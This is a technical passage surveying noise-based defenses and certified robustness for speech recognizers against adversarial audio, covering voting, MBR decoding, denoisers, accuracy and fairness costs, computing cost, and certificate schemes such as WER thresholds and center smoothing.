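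### How a vote can be worse than its inputs

ROVER treats each slot separately, so errors from different transcripts can end up in the same sentence. Suppose the speaker says "the boat left the port at nine", and three copies give:

- the **coat** left the **fort** at nine
- the **coat** left the port at **five**
- the boat left the **fort** at **five**

Every transcript has two errors, and each pair of transcripts has one error in common. "Coat", "fort" and "five" therefore each get two of the three votes. The combined transcript is "the coat left the fort at five", which has three errors, so the WER rises from 29% for each original transcript to 43%.

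If the alignment is perfect, the right word can lose the vote only where at least half the transcripts are wrong, so the voted transcript has at most twice as many errors as the average input. With three transcripts, at least two must be wrong, so the limit is 1.5 times the average, which this example reaches. A poor alignment can cause further errors.

Fiscus found many segments where an individual system did better than ROVER's vote, sometimes because it alone had the right words and the others outvoted it. ROVER still did better on most segments. For a defender, the risk is greatest when the noisy copies produce the same errors, as they would if an adversarial perturbation survived the noise.

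### Choosing the transcript closest to the others

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding avoids mixing transcripts. It compares every transcript with all the others and returns the one with the smallest total distance:

ŷ = the transcript y in H that minimizes Σ d(y, y′) over all y′ in H

H is the set of transcripts, and d can be the edit distance in words. In the "boat" example, every pair of transcripts is two edits apart, so all three tie under MBR. Any choice has two errors, one fewer than the vote's output. In the "kitchen" example, every pair is also two edits apart, and any choice has one error, while ROVER's output has none. MBR can't combine the correct parts of different transcripts, but it also can't produce a sentence worse than all of them.

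Recent tests of MBR on speech recognizers are encouraging, though they don't use noisy copies. Jinnai drew up to 64 transcripts of the same recording at random from each model's output probabilities, and compared MBR with beam search, the usual method of looking for the most probable transcript. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 3.6% with beam search, 3.1% with MBR using four samples, and 2.9% with MBR using 64. With background noise as loud as the speech, MBR reduced the WER from about 8.1% to 5.7%.

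MBR did much worse on noisy recordings of meetings, where it raised the WER from 38.0% to 56.8%. Jinnai traced the problem to utterances shorter than six words. These tests measured similarity with BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences and often finds none between very short transcripts.

The minimum Bayes risk (MBR) method also left room for improvement on longer transcripts. In a test on clean speech, its word error rate was 3.3%, while always picking the best of the 64 samples would have given 1.3%.

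Sampling did not work for the CTC model Wav2Vec 2.0, because its probabilities were so peaked that it produced the same transcript every time unless the randomness was high enough to ruin the output. Olivier and Raj's many different transcripts from DeepSpeech 2 suggest that noisy copies could provide the missing variety, but variety alone may not be enough. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) combines MBR with a language model to choose among candidate transcripts from CTC models. This significantly improved results in 11 of 13 conditions, but when the background noise was as loud as the speech, the gain was only 0.24 percentage points and not significant.

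More samples bring MBR closer to the best choice for the distribution they come from. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, so four times as many samples would halve it. The guarantee doesn't help if the distribution is wrong. If an attack makes most noisy copies produce similar versions of the attacker's sentence, MBR will choose one of them.

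## What does the noise cost on ordinary speech?

The defender doesn't know which recordings are hostile, so honest users get the noise too. They pay for it with extra errors, and the defender pays with extra computation. Olivier and Raj measured the errors on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, with nobody attacking. Without any noise, DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 9.7% and their Transformer 5.7%. With noise, the figures were:

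| System | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, noise only | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSpeech 2, filter | 17% | 33% |
| DeepSpeech 2, fine-tuning | 11% | 16% |
| DeepSpeech 2, fine-tuning and filter | 12% | 18% |
| DeepSpeech 2, filter and vote | 14% | 26% |
| DeepSpeech 2, fine-tuning and vote | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer, noise only | 12% | 35% |
| Transformer, filter | 9.1% | 19% |
| Transformer, filter and vote | 8.1% | 15% |

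Olivier and Raj give σ as 0.1 and 0.2 in their text but 0.01 and 0.02 in their tables. The tables must be right. The reported SNR for the lower setting is 10 to 14 dB. With σ = 0.1, the speech would need an RMS level of 0.32 to 0.5 to reach that, which is implausibly loud on a scale where full volume is 1. With σ = 0.01, it needs only 0.03 to 0.05. The reported SNR for the higher setting is 7 to 11 dB, only 3 dB lower, but doubling σ lowers the SNR by 6 dB, so one of the two ranges is off by about 3 dB.

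### Fine-tuning and filtering

Olivier and Raj fine-tuned a version of DeepSpeech 2 trained on clean speech, giving it one more pass through the training data with Gaussian noise added at the same σ as the defense. This removed most of the increase in WER. At σ = 0.01, the increase over the undefended model fell from 17 percentage points to about one.

Fine-tuning, however, made the model itself less accurate on speech without added noise. On the 100 recordings that Olivier and Raj used for their attack tests, the original model had a WER of 8%, while the fine-tuned versions had 12% and 13% without noise. A platform that switched the noise off for trusted users would therefore need to keep the original model to get its old accuracy back.

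*ASR Under Noise* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for the tiny version of Whisper on Javanese. Training on noisy speech lowered the WER at 0 dB from 101.5% to 90.9%, but raised it on clean speech from 60.4% to 65.1%. At 10 dB and above, the noise-trained model had the higher WER.

The enhancement filter needs no retraining. It cuts the recording into short windows and estimates, for each frequency, the ratio ξ of speech power to noise power. It then multiplies the sound at that frequency by a gain, which in the standard Wiener form is

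gain = ξ / (1 + ξ)

The filter keeps 90% of the amplitude where the speech has nine times the power of the noise, and 10% where the noise has nine times the power of the speech. Unlike most users of such filters, the defender knows exactly how loud the noise is, because they added it.

Filtering removed more than half of the extra errors on DeepSpeech 2. Olivier and Raj also tried SEGAN, a neural network for speech enhancement, but it did worse than the filter. They suspect this is because its developers trained it on realistic background noise, not Gaussian noise.

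Using both remedies together gave slightly more errors than fine-tuning alone. Olivier and Raj don't explain this, but the two remedies probably do the same job. A model trained on noisy speech learns to separate the speech from the noise, and it can use what it has learned about words to do so. The filter has no information about words and can only remove sound. If it removes a faint consonant along with the noise, the recognizer can't recover it. Unfamiliar distortions from the filter are an unlikely reason for the extra errors, because Olivier and Raj trained the combined version on filtered noisy speech.

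Olivier and Raj's final systems add a ROVER vote over 16 noisy copies. On the full test set, the fine-tuned version of DeepSpeech 2 had error rates of 9% at σ = 0.01 and 12% at σ = 0.02, so the defense caused essentially no loss of accuracy at the lower noise level. The version for users who can't retrain their model had error rates of 14% and 26%. Its error rates were higher on the 100 attack-test recordings, at 17% or 20% for σ = 0.01 and 31% or 36% for σ = 0.02, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses.

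The Transformer did best without retraining, at 8.1% and 15%. Olivier and Raj didn't fine-tune it on noise, so these figures probably overstate how much the noise hurts recognition. Żelasko and colleagues' noise-trained Transformer did better at σ = 0.01 even without a vote.

### Learned denoisers

In denoised smoothing, the defender places a neural network trained to remove Gaussian noise in front of an unmodified classifier, and the certificate then covers the two together. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, tested this on recordings of the ten spoken digits. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, which normally generates audio by removing noise in many small steps. They picked the step whose noise level matched σ and removed all the noise at once. With σ = 0.5, the results were:

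| Classifier | Correct label certified, any radius | Radius 0.25 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 30% | 21% | 4% |
| Trained on noisy clips | 49% | 39% | 14% |
| Unmodified, with denoiser | 45% | 40% | 21% |

The denoiser roughly matched noise training at small radii and beat it at large ones. But the unmodified classifier labels all of the test clips correctly without noise, so smoothing removes more than half of that accuracy. The noise has ten times the amplitude of speech with an RMS level of 0.05. In return, the certificates become large enough to matter. For a one-second clip at that speech level, a radius of 0.25 corresponds to an SNR of 28 dB, close to the point where people start to notice a perturbation.

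The same diffusion model reduced accuracy far less when it was used with much less noise and no vote. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 100% to 97% on ordinary digits and from 100% to 91% on a second keyword collection. These are all single-label tasks. For full recognizers, Olivier and Raj thought a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise might work, but doubted that it would beat their simple filter, because the main advantage of neural enhancers is on more complex noise.

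### Newer recognizers

DeepSpeech 2 was already an old design in 2021. Cho, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Stride-k Subsampling*, added white noise to 200 clean audiobook recordings and transcribed them with two Whisper models:

| SNR | Whisper Small | Whisper Large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| 20 dB | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 10 dB | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| 5 dB | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| 0 dB | 27.7% | 15.3% |

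Noise at 10 dB, which is at least as loud as Olivier and Raj's lower setting, adds 0.8 percentage points to the WER of Large-v3. Their lower setting added 17 points for DeepSpeech 2 and 6 for the 2021 Transformer. At 5 dB, the increase for Large-v3 is 3.1 points, compared with 53 for DeepSpeech 2 and 29 for the Transformer at σ = 0.02. The recordings differ, so the ratios are rough, but the increase for Large-v3 is about a twentieth of that for DeepSpeech 2 and an eighth of that for the Transformer. Large-v3 uses one pass and no fine-tuning, filter or vote.

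Smoothing still makes smaller models noticeably less accurate. In Olivier and Raj's brief test on Whisper's base model, it raised the WER on ordinary speech from 3.4% to 9.6% at σ = 0.02 and to 18.9% at σ = 0.03.

Results for very loud noise depend heavily on the test. At 0 dB, Olivier and Raj measured a WER for Whisper's small model nearly twice as high as Cho and colleagues did. The sampling rate may explain part of the difference. Cho and colleagues' recordings have 24,000 samples per second and Whisper uses 16,000, so if they added the noise before converting the audio, the conversion would have removed a third of the noise's power. That would lower the noise by less than 2 dB, however.

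A newer recognizer isn't always a more tolerant one. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, tested many models with white noise at 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB. They divided each rise in WER by an estimate of how much the noise had degraded the sound, then averaged the results. The scores below are for LibriSpeech. They are useful for ranking models but aren't word error rates:

| Model | WER, clean speech | White-noise score (lower is better) |
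|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Canary 1B | 1.7% | 2.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | 3.5 |
| Whisper base | 5.9% | 11.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 1.8% | 17.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.0% | 28.2 |
| DeepSpeech | 15.1% | 28.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 3.7% | 36.4 |

The base version of wav2vec 2.0 makes a quarter as many errors as DeepSpeech on clean speech, yet loses more accuracy to white noise. Accuracy on clean audiobooks is therefore a poor predictor of how much a noise defense will reduce accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that larger models tend to be more robust, while the amount of training data made only a minor difference.

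The kind of error matters as well, because invented text can be more harmful than a missing word, for instance in a medical record. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) examined transcripts of noisy speech after various enhancement systems had processed it. Whisper models left out the fewest words but inserted the most at low SNRs. They sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, and in the worst case the inserted words pushed the WER above 2,000%. A vote across transcripts of the noisy copies should remove much of the invented text, unless most of them contain the same invention.

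### Who pays more?

If the defender uses the same σ for everyone, the noise causes more transcription errors for quiet speakers. Suppose σ gives a typical speaker an SNR of 10 dB. Someone who speaks 10 dB more quietly gets 0 dB. In Cho and colleagues' test, going from 10 dB to 0 dB raised WER from 5.0% to 15.3% on Large-v3 and from 7.9% to 27.7% on Small. The defender can reduce this gap by scaling all recordings to the same level before adding noise. Scaling doesn't help with quiet words in an otherwise loud recording, and a certificate would have to account for the attacker's influence on it.

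Whispering is a harder case. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper, without added noise. Error rates for several current systems, including those from Google and ElevenLabs, changed by less than one percentage point. The error rate rose from 1.5% to 11.5% in one setup of the Whisper model and from 1.0% to 42.9% in another, mostly because a component that decides which parts of a recording contain speech had discarded the whispers.

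Noise makes whispered speech even harder to recognize. In *WhisperVC-AV* (2026), a system converts whispered Mandarin into normal-sounding speech and then transcribes it. Background noise raised its character error rate from 13.7% to 23.9% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, and to 53.0% at 0 dB. In the related task of recognizing who is speaking, *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) found that noise generally hurts whispered speech more than normal speech at the same signal-to-noise ratio. Amplifying a whisper would therefore not remove the whole disadvantage.

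Recordings that are already noisy can tolerate less defensive noise. The powers of independent noises add, so if a recording has a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, defensive noise as strong as the background lowers it to about 2 dB. If the background resembled white noise, Large-v3's WER would then be between 7.3% and 15.3%. The same defensive noise on a clean recording would raise WER from 4.2% to 7.3%.

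The evidence on accents is indirect. Shah and colleagues tested 640 clean recordings of people with non-American English accents, but didn't add noise to them. Whisper large-v2 scored 11.2, Whisper base 30.1 and wav2vec 2.0 large 60.6. If a model barely recognizes an accented word, less noise should be enough to make it miss the word. Noise therefore probably harms recognition more for accented speech, but this would need a direct test.

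White noise harmed recognition more on Spanish audiobooks than on the English collections. Whisper large-v2's score rose from an average of 2.9 in English to 5.5 in Spanish, Canary's from 2.7 to 7.6, and Whisper base's from 9.6 to 25.8. A defender who chooses σ by testing on English could therefore harm recognition much more for Spanish speakers than for English speakers.

### Computing cost

Adding noise once adds almost no computation to normal transcription. A vote over 16 copies takes 16 times as much computation, though Olivier and Raj point out that a graphics card can usually process all 16 in one batch, which keeps the delay short. Certifying a useful radius takes 10,000 copies or more.

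Cho and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations for one pass through each Whisper model. Multiplying their figures gives the following totals per recording. The last column assumes a graphics card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, which is optimistic for this kind of model:

| Copies | Small, trillions of operations | Large, trillions of operations | Time for Large |
|---|---|---|---|
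| 1 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 0.03 seconds |
| 16 | 6.1 | 42 | 0.4 seconds |
| 10,000 | 3,820 | 26,000 | 4 minutes |
| 100,000 | 38,200 | 260,000 | 43 minutes |

Whisper's encoder always processes 30 seconds of audio, padding shorter recordings with silence, so a two-word command takes nearly as much computation as a long sentence. Olivier and Raj, who worked with a single consumer graphics card, considered tens of thousands of passes per sentence infeasible.

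A larger model is a better use of computation than a vote for improving accuracy on ordinary speech. A 16-copy vote with Whisper Small needs sixteen passes, which take more than twice as many operations as one pass through Large. At 10 dB, the vote would have to remove 36% of Small's errors to match one pass through Large-v3. In Olivier and Raj's experiments, a 16-copy vote removed 11% to 26% of errors.

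A denoiser adds computation for every noisy copy. Running a diffusion model step by step multiplies that computation by the number of steps, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that errors also accumulate across the steps. Wu and colleagues' one-step version avoids both problems, but their certificates still took 100,000 runs of both the denoiser and the classifier for each clip.

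Shortcuts that speed up a recognizer may raise its error rate much more on noisy speech than on clean speech. Cho and colleagues cut Whisper's operations by more than half by dropping every second piece of the audio representation before the encoder and again after it. On clean speech, this raised Large-v3's WER only from 4.2% to 5.1%. With white noise at 10 dB, it raised Large-v3's WER from 5.0% to 11.9% and Small's from 7.9% to 28.2%. Dropping pieces only after the encoder did almost no harm at any noise level, but it saves just a few percent of the computation.

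## What can be guaranteed when the output is a sentence?

In its simplest form, the certificate for single labels requires more than half of the noisy copies to give the same answer, which rarely happens with whole sentences. If word errors are independent, the chance of getting each word wrong has to be below 3.4% for a 20-word sentence to come out identically in more than half of the copies. For a certified radius of σ, that chance has to be below 0.9%. Even with a filter or noise training, Olivier and Raj's recognizers got at least 9% of words wrong in a single noisy pass.

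Short commands are easier to certify. Cho and colleagues measured a word error rate of about 5% for Whisper Large-v3 with white noise at 10 dB. At that rate, the recognizer transcribes a five-word command correctly in 77% of noisy copies, which is enough to certify a radius of 0.75σ.

The two-label form of the theorem requires only that one transcript be more probable than any other. If one transcript had a probability of 2% and no other had more than 1%, the radius would be 0.14σ. But the defender has to establish this difference by sampling. If 200 of 10,000 noisy copies produced one transcript and 100 produced the next most common, they would support a radius of only about 0.03σ.

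### Asking a yes-or-no question

Olivier and Raj drop the requirement that the sentences be identical. The defender fixes a reference sentence s and a threshold k, then checks whether each noisy transcript's WER relative to s is below k. The check has only two possible results, however many different transcripts there are.

Let f be the recognizer, let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let

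p = P(WER(f(x + ε), s) < k)

If p is above 1/2, then for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p),

P(WER(f(x + δ + ε), s) < k) > 1/2

To prove this, define h(z) = 1 if WER(f(z), s) < k, and h(z) = 0 otherwise. This h is a classifier with two labels, and the single-label theorem holds for any classifier, so h returns 1 on at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the noisy copies of x + δ. That share is above 1/2 whenever ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

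A looser threshold gives a larger radius. The table shows this for a 20-word sentence, taking s to be the correct sentence and ignoring sampling error. Noise gives each word an independent 10% chance of being transcribed wrongly.

| Threshold on WER | Errors allowed | Noisy transcripts that qualify | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0 | 12% | none |
| Below 10% | 1 | 39% | none |
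| Below 15% | 2 | 68% | 0.46σ |
| Below 20% | 3 | 87% | 1.11σ |
| Below 25% | 4 | 96% | 1.72σ |
| Below 30% | 5 | 99% | 2.28σ |

The defender must also choose a sentence s, and Olivier and Raj suggest using the output of the ROVER vote. Estimating p then requires a fresh batch of copies, as it does with single labels.

Olivier and Raj stated this result but did not compute certificates with it, since they expected to need tens of thousands of passes per sentence. Shamsaie and Modarressi are therefore mistaken when they say the 2021 defense certified transcripts.

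Computing time is less of an obstacle today, at least for recordings that don't need immediate transcription. In the table's four-error row, 1,000 copies would typically certify about 1.5σ and 100 copies about 1.1σ. Running 1,000 copies through Whisper's large model would take around 26 seconds on the graphics card assumed earlier.

Defenders can also stop sampling once the answer is clear. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) reports that adaptive sampling cut computation up to 55-fold when the radius was fixed in advance. Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026), in *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, report a 20-fold reduction in samples. Their benchmarks are image collections, and the savings on speech could be smaller if more recordings fall near the threshold.

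### What the WER certificate leaves open

The proposition is about single noisy transcripts, but the defense outputs a vote over 16 of them. Say that a share q of the noisy transcripts of an attacked recording have a WER below k. The others can be arbitrarily bad. A word can lose the vote only if at least half of the transcripts have it wrong, and the bad transcripts make up at most 1 − q of that half. The good ones have to supply the remaining q − 1/2, and they have a limited number of errors to spend. With perfect alignment, the WER of the voted transcript is therefore at most

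q·k / (q − 1/2)

This limit is 2.25k for q = 0.9 and 6k for q = 0.6. It becomes useless as q approaches 1/2, and the proposition guarantees no more than that near the edge of the radius. Even if every transcript qualifies, the voted transcript can be worse than the ones it combines, as in the earlier "boat" example.

The certificate also doesn't show that s is correct. If s has two errors and the certificate allows one more, a transcript within the guarantee can have three. As with single labels, s may be the sentence the attacker intended if the perturbation was larger than the certified radius.

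The most serious weakness is that WER gives every word the same weight. For the ten-word instruction "do not give the patient more than two tablets today", a threshold of 0.2 allows one error, so a certified transcript can omit "not" or replace "two" with "ten". Lowering the threshold to 0.1 allows no errors, which again requires the sentence to be identical.

### Certifying a command

The proof doesn't depend on any property of WER, so the defender can replace "WER below k" with any yes-or-no question about the transcript, such as "does it contain the command to unlock the door?" If a share p of the noisy transcripts don't contain the command, most still won't contain it under any perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

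A voice assistant could use this by unlocking the door only if most noisy transcripts contain the command. It would then act on the certified majority vote itself, rather than on a single transcript that could differ from it. Transcription accuracy also matters much less. Noise may garble half of a conversation about dinner, but it will hardly ever turn it into "unlock the door", so p can be very close to 1 even when the WER is very high.

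When a classifier sorts speech into many categories, confusion between harmless actions can shrink the certified radius. Suppose the noisy copies of a request divide between playing music (40%), setting a timer (35%), checking the weather (24%) and unlocking the door (1%). The certificate for "play music" has a radius of only 0.07σ, while the one for "don't unlock the door" has a radius of 2.33σ because it groups the three harmless actions together.

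This may have limited the results of Shamsaie and Modarressi, who sorted a voice assistant's replies into nine types of intent. At a radius of 0.5, they certified 47.0% of decisions with noise on the latents, but only 31.5% with noise on the input. Many of the failures in both cases may have been confusions between intents that pose no risk.

The assistant can also require more than a majority. If it unlocks the door only when 99% of noisy transcripts contain the command, an attacker has to raise the command's share from its original value q₀ to 0.99, which takes a perturbation of length at least

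σ · (Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(q₀))

If the command appears in none of 10,000 noisy copies of the original recording, the defender can set an upper bound of 0.0007 on q₀, and the stricter rule raises the radius from 3.2σ to 5.5σ. But the assistant will then refuse honest users whenever noise hides the command in more than 1% of copies. In the earlier ten-second example, the stricter rule would extend the certificate from an SNR of 56 dB to about 51 dB, at which the perturbation is still far quieter than anything people would notice.

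The certificate also applies in reverse, starting from the recording that the assistant receives. If 99% of the recording's noisy copies contain the command, no perturbation smaller than 2.33σ can have added the command to speech whose noisy copies mostly lacked it.

Protection is weaker when the danger is a missing word. For the platform that filters hateful speech, it is easy to certify that a harmless recording won't trigger the filter, because noise rarely turns harmless speech into a slur. Certifying that a hateful recording will trigger it is harder, because the recognizer must transcribe the slur despite the noise. If it does so in 80% of noisy copies, the certified radius is 0.84σ.

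*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) calls the two aims stability, which means that an attacker can't change the output at all, and validity, which means that they can't produce a particular harmful output. The paper covers language models whose training data an attacker has altered, but the distinction applies equally to speech. In one of its examples, changing the opening words of cleaning advice is harmless, but changing the advice from mixing bleach with water to mixing it with ammonia is dangerous.

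The certificate covers only the outputs that the defender has listed as harmful. A rule that looks for "unlock the door" misses "open up the front door". The defender can avoid some of these gaps by checking whether the software that interprets the transcript would send the unlock signal. The theorem treats that software as part of the classifier, so the certificate remains valid.

### Returning the most central transcript

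A dictation user needs a transcript, so a list of certified yes-or-no answers is not enough. In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) developed a method that returns a full output and limits how far an attacker can move it. It works for any kind of output, given a suitable measure of the distance d between two outputs. For transcripts, d can be the edit distance, counted in words.

A ball of radius r around a transcript contains every transcript within distance r of it. Center smoothing looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs and returns its center, written f̄(x).

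Now suppose the attacker can use any perturbation up to length ε₁. Let R be a radius such that, for every recording x′ within that distance of x, the ball of radius R around f̄(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs of x′. Then

d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ 2R

More than half of the noisy outputs of x′ lie in the ball of radius R around f̄(x), and at least half lie in the smallest ball around f̄(x′). These shares add up to more than 1, so some output y lies in both balls. The smallest ball around f̄(x′) has a radius of at most R, because the ball around f̄(x) already contains more than half of the outputs. So y is within R of both centers, and by the triangle inequality f̄(x) and f̄(x′) are at most 2R apart.

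Finding the exact center can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein approximate it:

1. Transcribe n noisy copies and choose the transcript with the smallest median distance to the others.
2. Transcribe n new copies to check that the ball around this choice contains about half of them. If it doesn't, abstain.
3. Transcribe m more copies and measure their distances from the chosen transcript. Find R̂, the distance within which a share q of them lie.
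4. Certify that no perturbation up to length ε₁ can move the output by more than 3R̂.

The factor is 3 instead of 2 because the ball around the chosen transcript may be twice as large as the smallest possible one. The share q has to be large enough that a majority remains in the ball after the perturbation:

q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ) + ε₁/σ) + √(ln(1/α₂) / 2m)

Here Δ is a safety margin and α₂ is the accepted chance of failure in the third step. Kumar and Goldstein mostly used Δ = 0.05 and α₂ = 0.005. With m = 10,000, q is 88.6% for perturbations up to σ and 99.95% for perturbations up to 2σ. For perturbations slightly larger than 2σ, q exceeds 100% and the procedure fails.

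Center smoothing gives disappointing results for the 20-word sentence with 10% errors. Suppose the chosen transcript is correct. For perturbations up to σ, R̂ is four edits, so the attacker could change up to 12 of the 20 words. For perturbations up to 2σ, R̂ is seven edits and the limit is 21, more than the length of the sentence. If noise affected only 2% of words, the limits would be 3 and 12 edits. Unlike the WER certificate, center smoothing covers the transcript the user receives, but because of the factor of 3, it is useful only with a recognizer that makes few errors on noisy audio.

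Center smoothing chooses a transcript much as minimum Bayes risk decoding does, but it minimizes the median distance instead of the total. This matters for security because a few noisy copies on which the recognizer outputs long passages that nobody spoke can greatly increase the total but barely affect the median. Finding the smallest median among 10,000 transcripts takes about 50 million comparisons, which is manageable for short sentences.

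WER is unsuitable as the distance because it depends on which transcript is the reference. If "stop" is the reference, "stop the car now" has three insertions and a WER of 300%. If the roles are reversed, the WER is 75%. The last step of the proof also uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, and WER violates it. The WER of "stop now or else" measured against "stop" is 300%, but going through "stop now" gives 100% for each half, or 200% in total.

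Word edit distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Kumar and Goldstein show that the guarantee can be adapted to distances that break both rules to some extent. An asymmetric distance can be made symmetric by taking the larger of its values in the two directions. If the distance between two outputs is never more than γ times the sum of their distances to a third, the limit of 2R becomes 2γR. For speech, it is simpler to count word edits, then divide by the length of the returned transcript to report a percentage.

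Kumar and Goldstein mention audio-to-text systems as an application, but their main experiments are on images. For a face detector, they certified that the boxes predicted with and without an attack would overlap by at least 80% under perturbations up to 2σ. Each certificate took one to three minutes on a single consumer graphics card. A box is an easier output than a sentence because noise tends to shift its edges only slightly, whereas a misheard word is wrong outright. Olivier and Raj noted the connection between center smoothing and their own proposition but did not pursue it.

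*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) use edit distance to certify classifiers against edits to an input text or other sequence, rather than to measure changes in an output transcript.

### Certifying words one at a time

A separate certificate for each word would show the user which words are in doubt, which a limit of three edits doesn't do. A similar approach exists for image segmentation, which labels every pixel of a picture. Kumar and Goldstein describe an earlier defense that applies randomized smoothing to each pixel separately. They object that uncertainty accumulates over the pixels, so large images often contain pixels that the method can't certify.

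The uncertainty accumulates because each certificate is based on a random sample and has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1% per word, the chance of at least one false certificate in a 25-word sentence can be as high as 2.5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of error by the number of tests. Each word is then allowed a 0.004% chance of error, and the chance of any false certificate in the sentence is at most 0.1%.

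For sentences, the correction lowers the largest possible radius only a little, from 3.20σ to 3.09σ with 10,000 copies and from 1.50σ to 1.30σ with 100. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels needs over 50,000 tests, which would lower the 100-copy radius to 0.98σ.

Guarantees are harder for speech than for images because words, unlike pixels, can change position. When noise removes the second word of a sentence, the fifth word becomes the fourth. ROVER's slots can't serve as fixed positions, because ROVER builds them from all the transcripts together and the theorem requires a question about each transcript alone. The defender can choose a sentence s from separate copies, align every new transcript with it, and check whether each word of s has a match. This shows which parts of s are stable, but an attack could still make the system start from a different s.

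Another option, which doesn't need s, is to check whether a given word appears anywhere in the transcript and return the set of words that appear in the transcripts of most noisy copies. Every inclusion and exclusion then has a valid certificate, but the order of the words is lost, so "the patient can eat nuts but not eggs" and "the patient can eat eggs but not nuts" give the same set.

Encoder-decoder models produce text in order, one piece, or token, at a time. Ghitu and Wicker warn against naively certifying each token as it comes. A certificate for the fifth token holds only if the first four stay the same, so it no longer applies if an attack changes the second.

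But the same dependence suggests a way to certify a whole sentence. At each step, the decoder could choose the next token by a vote across the noisy copies, then continue every copy from the winner. If each winner has a majority, it has a certified radius. A perturbation smaller than the smallest of these radii can't change the first token. The second vote then starts from the same text, so the second token can't change either, and so on to the end. The whole sentence is therefore certified, even if no complete transcript reaches a probability of 1/2.

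The least certain token sets the radius for the sentence. If the copies agree on every word except an unusual name, which wins with 60% of the vote, the whole sentence has a radius of 0.25σ. If a token has no majority, only the tokens before it are certified. The vote has to happen during decoding, so this wouldn't work with a recognizer that only returns finished text.

### An audit and a tournament

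In *What Was That Again?*, Cullen and colleagues combine checks on single words with the choice of a complete sentence. They start from the problem that a deployed recognizer has no correct transcript to compare its output with, so nobody can tell directly when it has made a mistake.

The system first runs a "Two-Sided Atomic Audit" on individual tokens, which certifies both a token's presence and "adversarial exclusion" (the abstract's term). A "Rank-Based Tournament" then selects the winning sequence. On four recognizer architectures, the system reduced WER by up to 55%, raised recall, and lowered the rank correlation between confidence and WER. This correlation should be strongly negative, so that the transcripts with the highest confidence have the fewest errors.

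The audit accumulates evidence as "statistical wealth", a term from a branch of statistics that treats a test as a series of bets. *Halt Fast!*, by Cullen and colleagues, uses a closely related method for randomized smoothing and shares three authors with the speech paper, so the audit probably works similarly.

In a simple version, the tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that a word appears in more than half of all noisy transcripts. The tester stakes 80% of the current wealth each time, which multiplies it by 1.8 when the word appears and by 0.2 when it doesn't. If the word appears in at most half of all noisy transcripts, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%. A word passes when the wealth reaches 1,000, which takes 12 noisy copies if the word appears every time and 16 if it is missing once. The tester can check the wealth after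 each copy and stop as soon as the result is clear, whereas an ordinary test needs a sample size fixed in advance.

A test like this shows how the recognizer behaves under the defender's noise. To prove robustness against an attacker, the researchers would also need to bound how much a perturbation can change those probabilities. For Gaussian noise, the single-label theorem provides such a bound, and converting the test's result into a radius would be easy.

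The title includes "Certified Robustness", and the abstract mentions word-level and sentence-level certifications. But the abstract calls the mechanism "certification-inspired" and gives no radius, limit on the perturbation, or result under an adaptive attack, where the perturbation is designed to survive the noise. The abstract supports only statistical stability under sampled noise and a large gain in accuracy. That gain is still interesting, because Olivier and Raj's defense at best kept accuracy on ordinary speech about the same.

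### Do certificates make a system secure?

A valid certificate can still be of little use to the system's operator. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that certification research hasn't yet shown that its methods can protect systems in practice. One of their objections, which they call detection without distinction, is that a certificate can show that no nearby input would change the answer, but doesn't reveal whether the input has been attacked.

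This leaves the operator of a speech recognizer unsure what to do with a recording that fails certification, which may be an attack or mumbled speech. A recording that passes may still be an attack with a perturbation larger than the radius. Rejecting every recording that fails would mostly shut out quiet speakers and people whose accents the recognizer handles badly, and it would still let the stronger attacks through.

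The position paper also criticizes the lack of clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes. The choice can be difficult for speech because schemes may guarantee different things, so ranking them by radius makes no sense. For example, one scheme might guarantee at most three word errors at 1.1σ, another at most 12 edits at σ, and a third only that the door stays locked.

Finally, Cullen, Montague and colleagues worry about the expectations that a word like "guaranteed" creates. Some developers of certified defenses share this concern. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* acknowledges that its certificates don't yet extend to realistic perturbations and warns that malicious actors could use such methods to persuade regulators that an unsafe system is safe.

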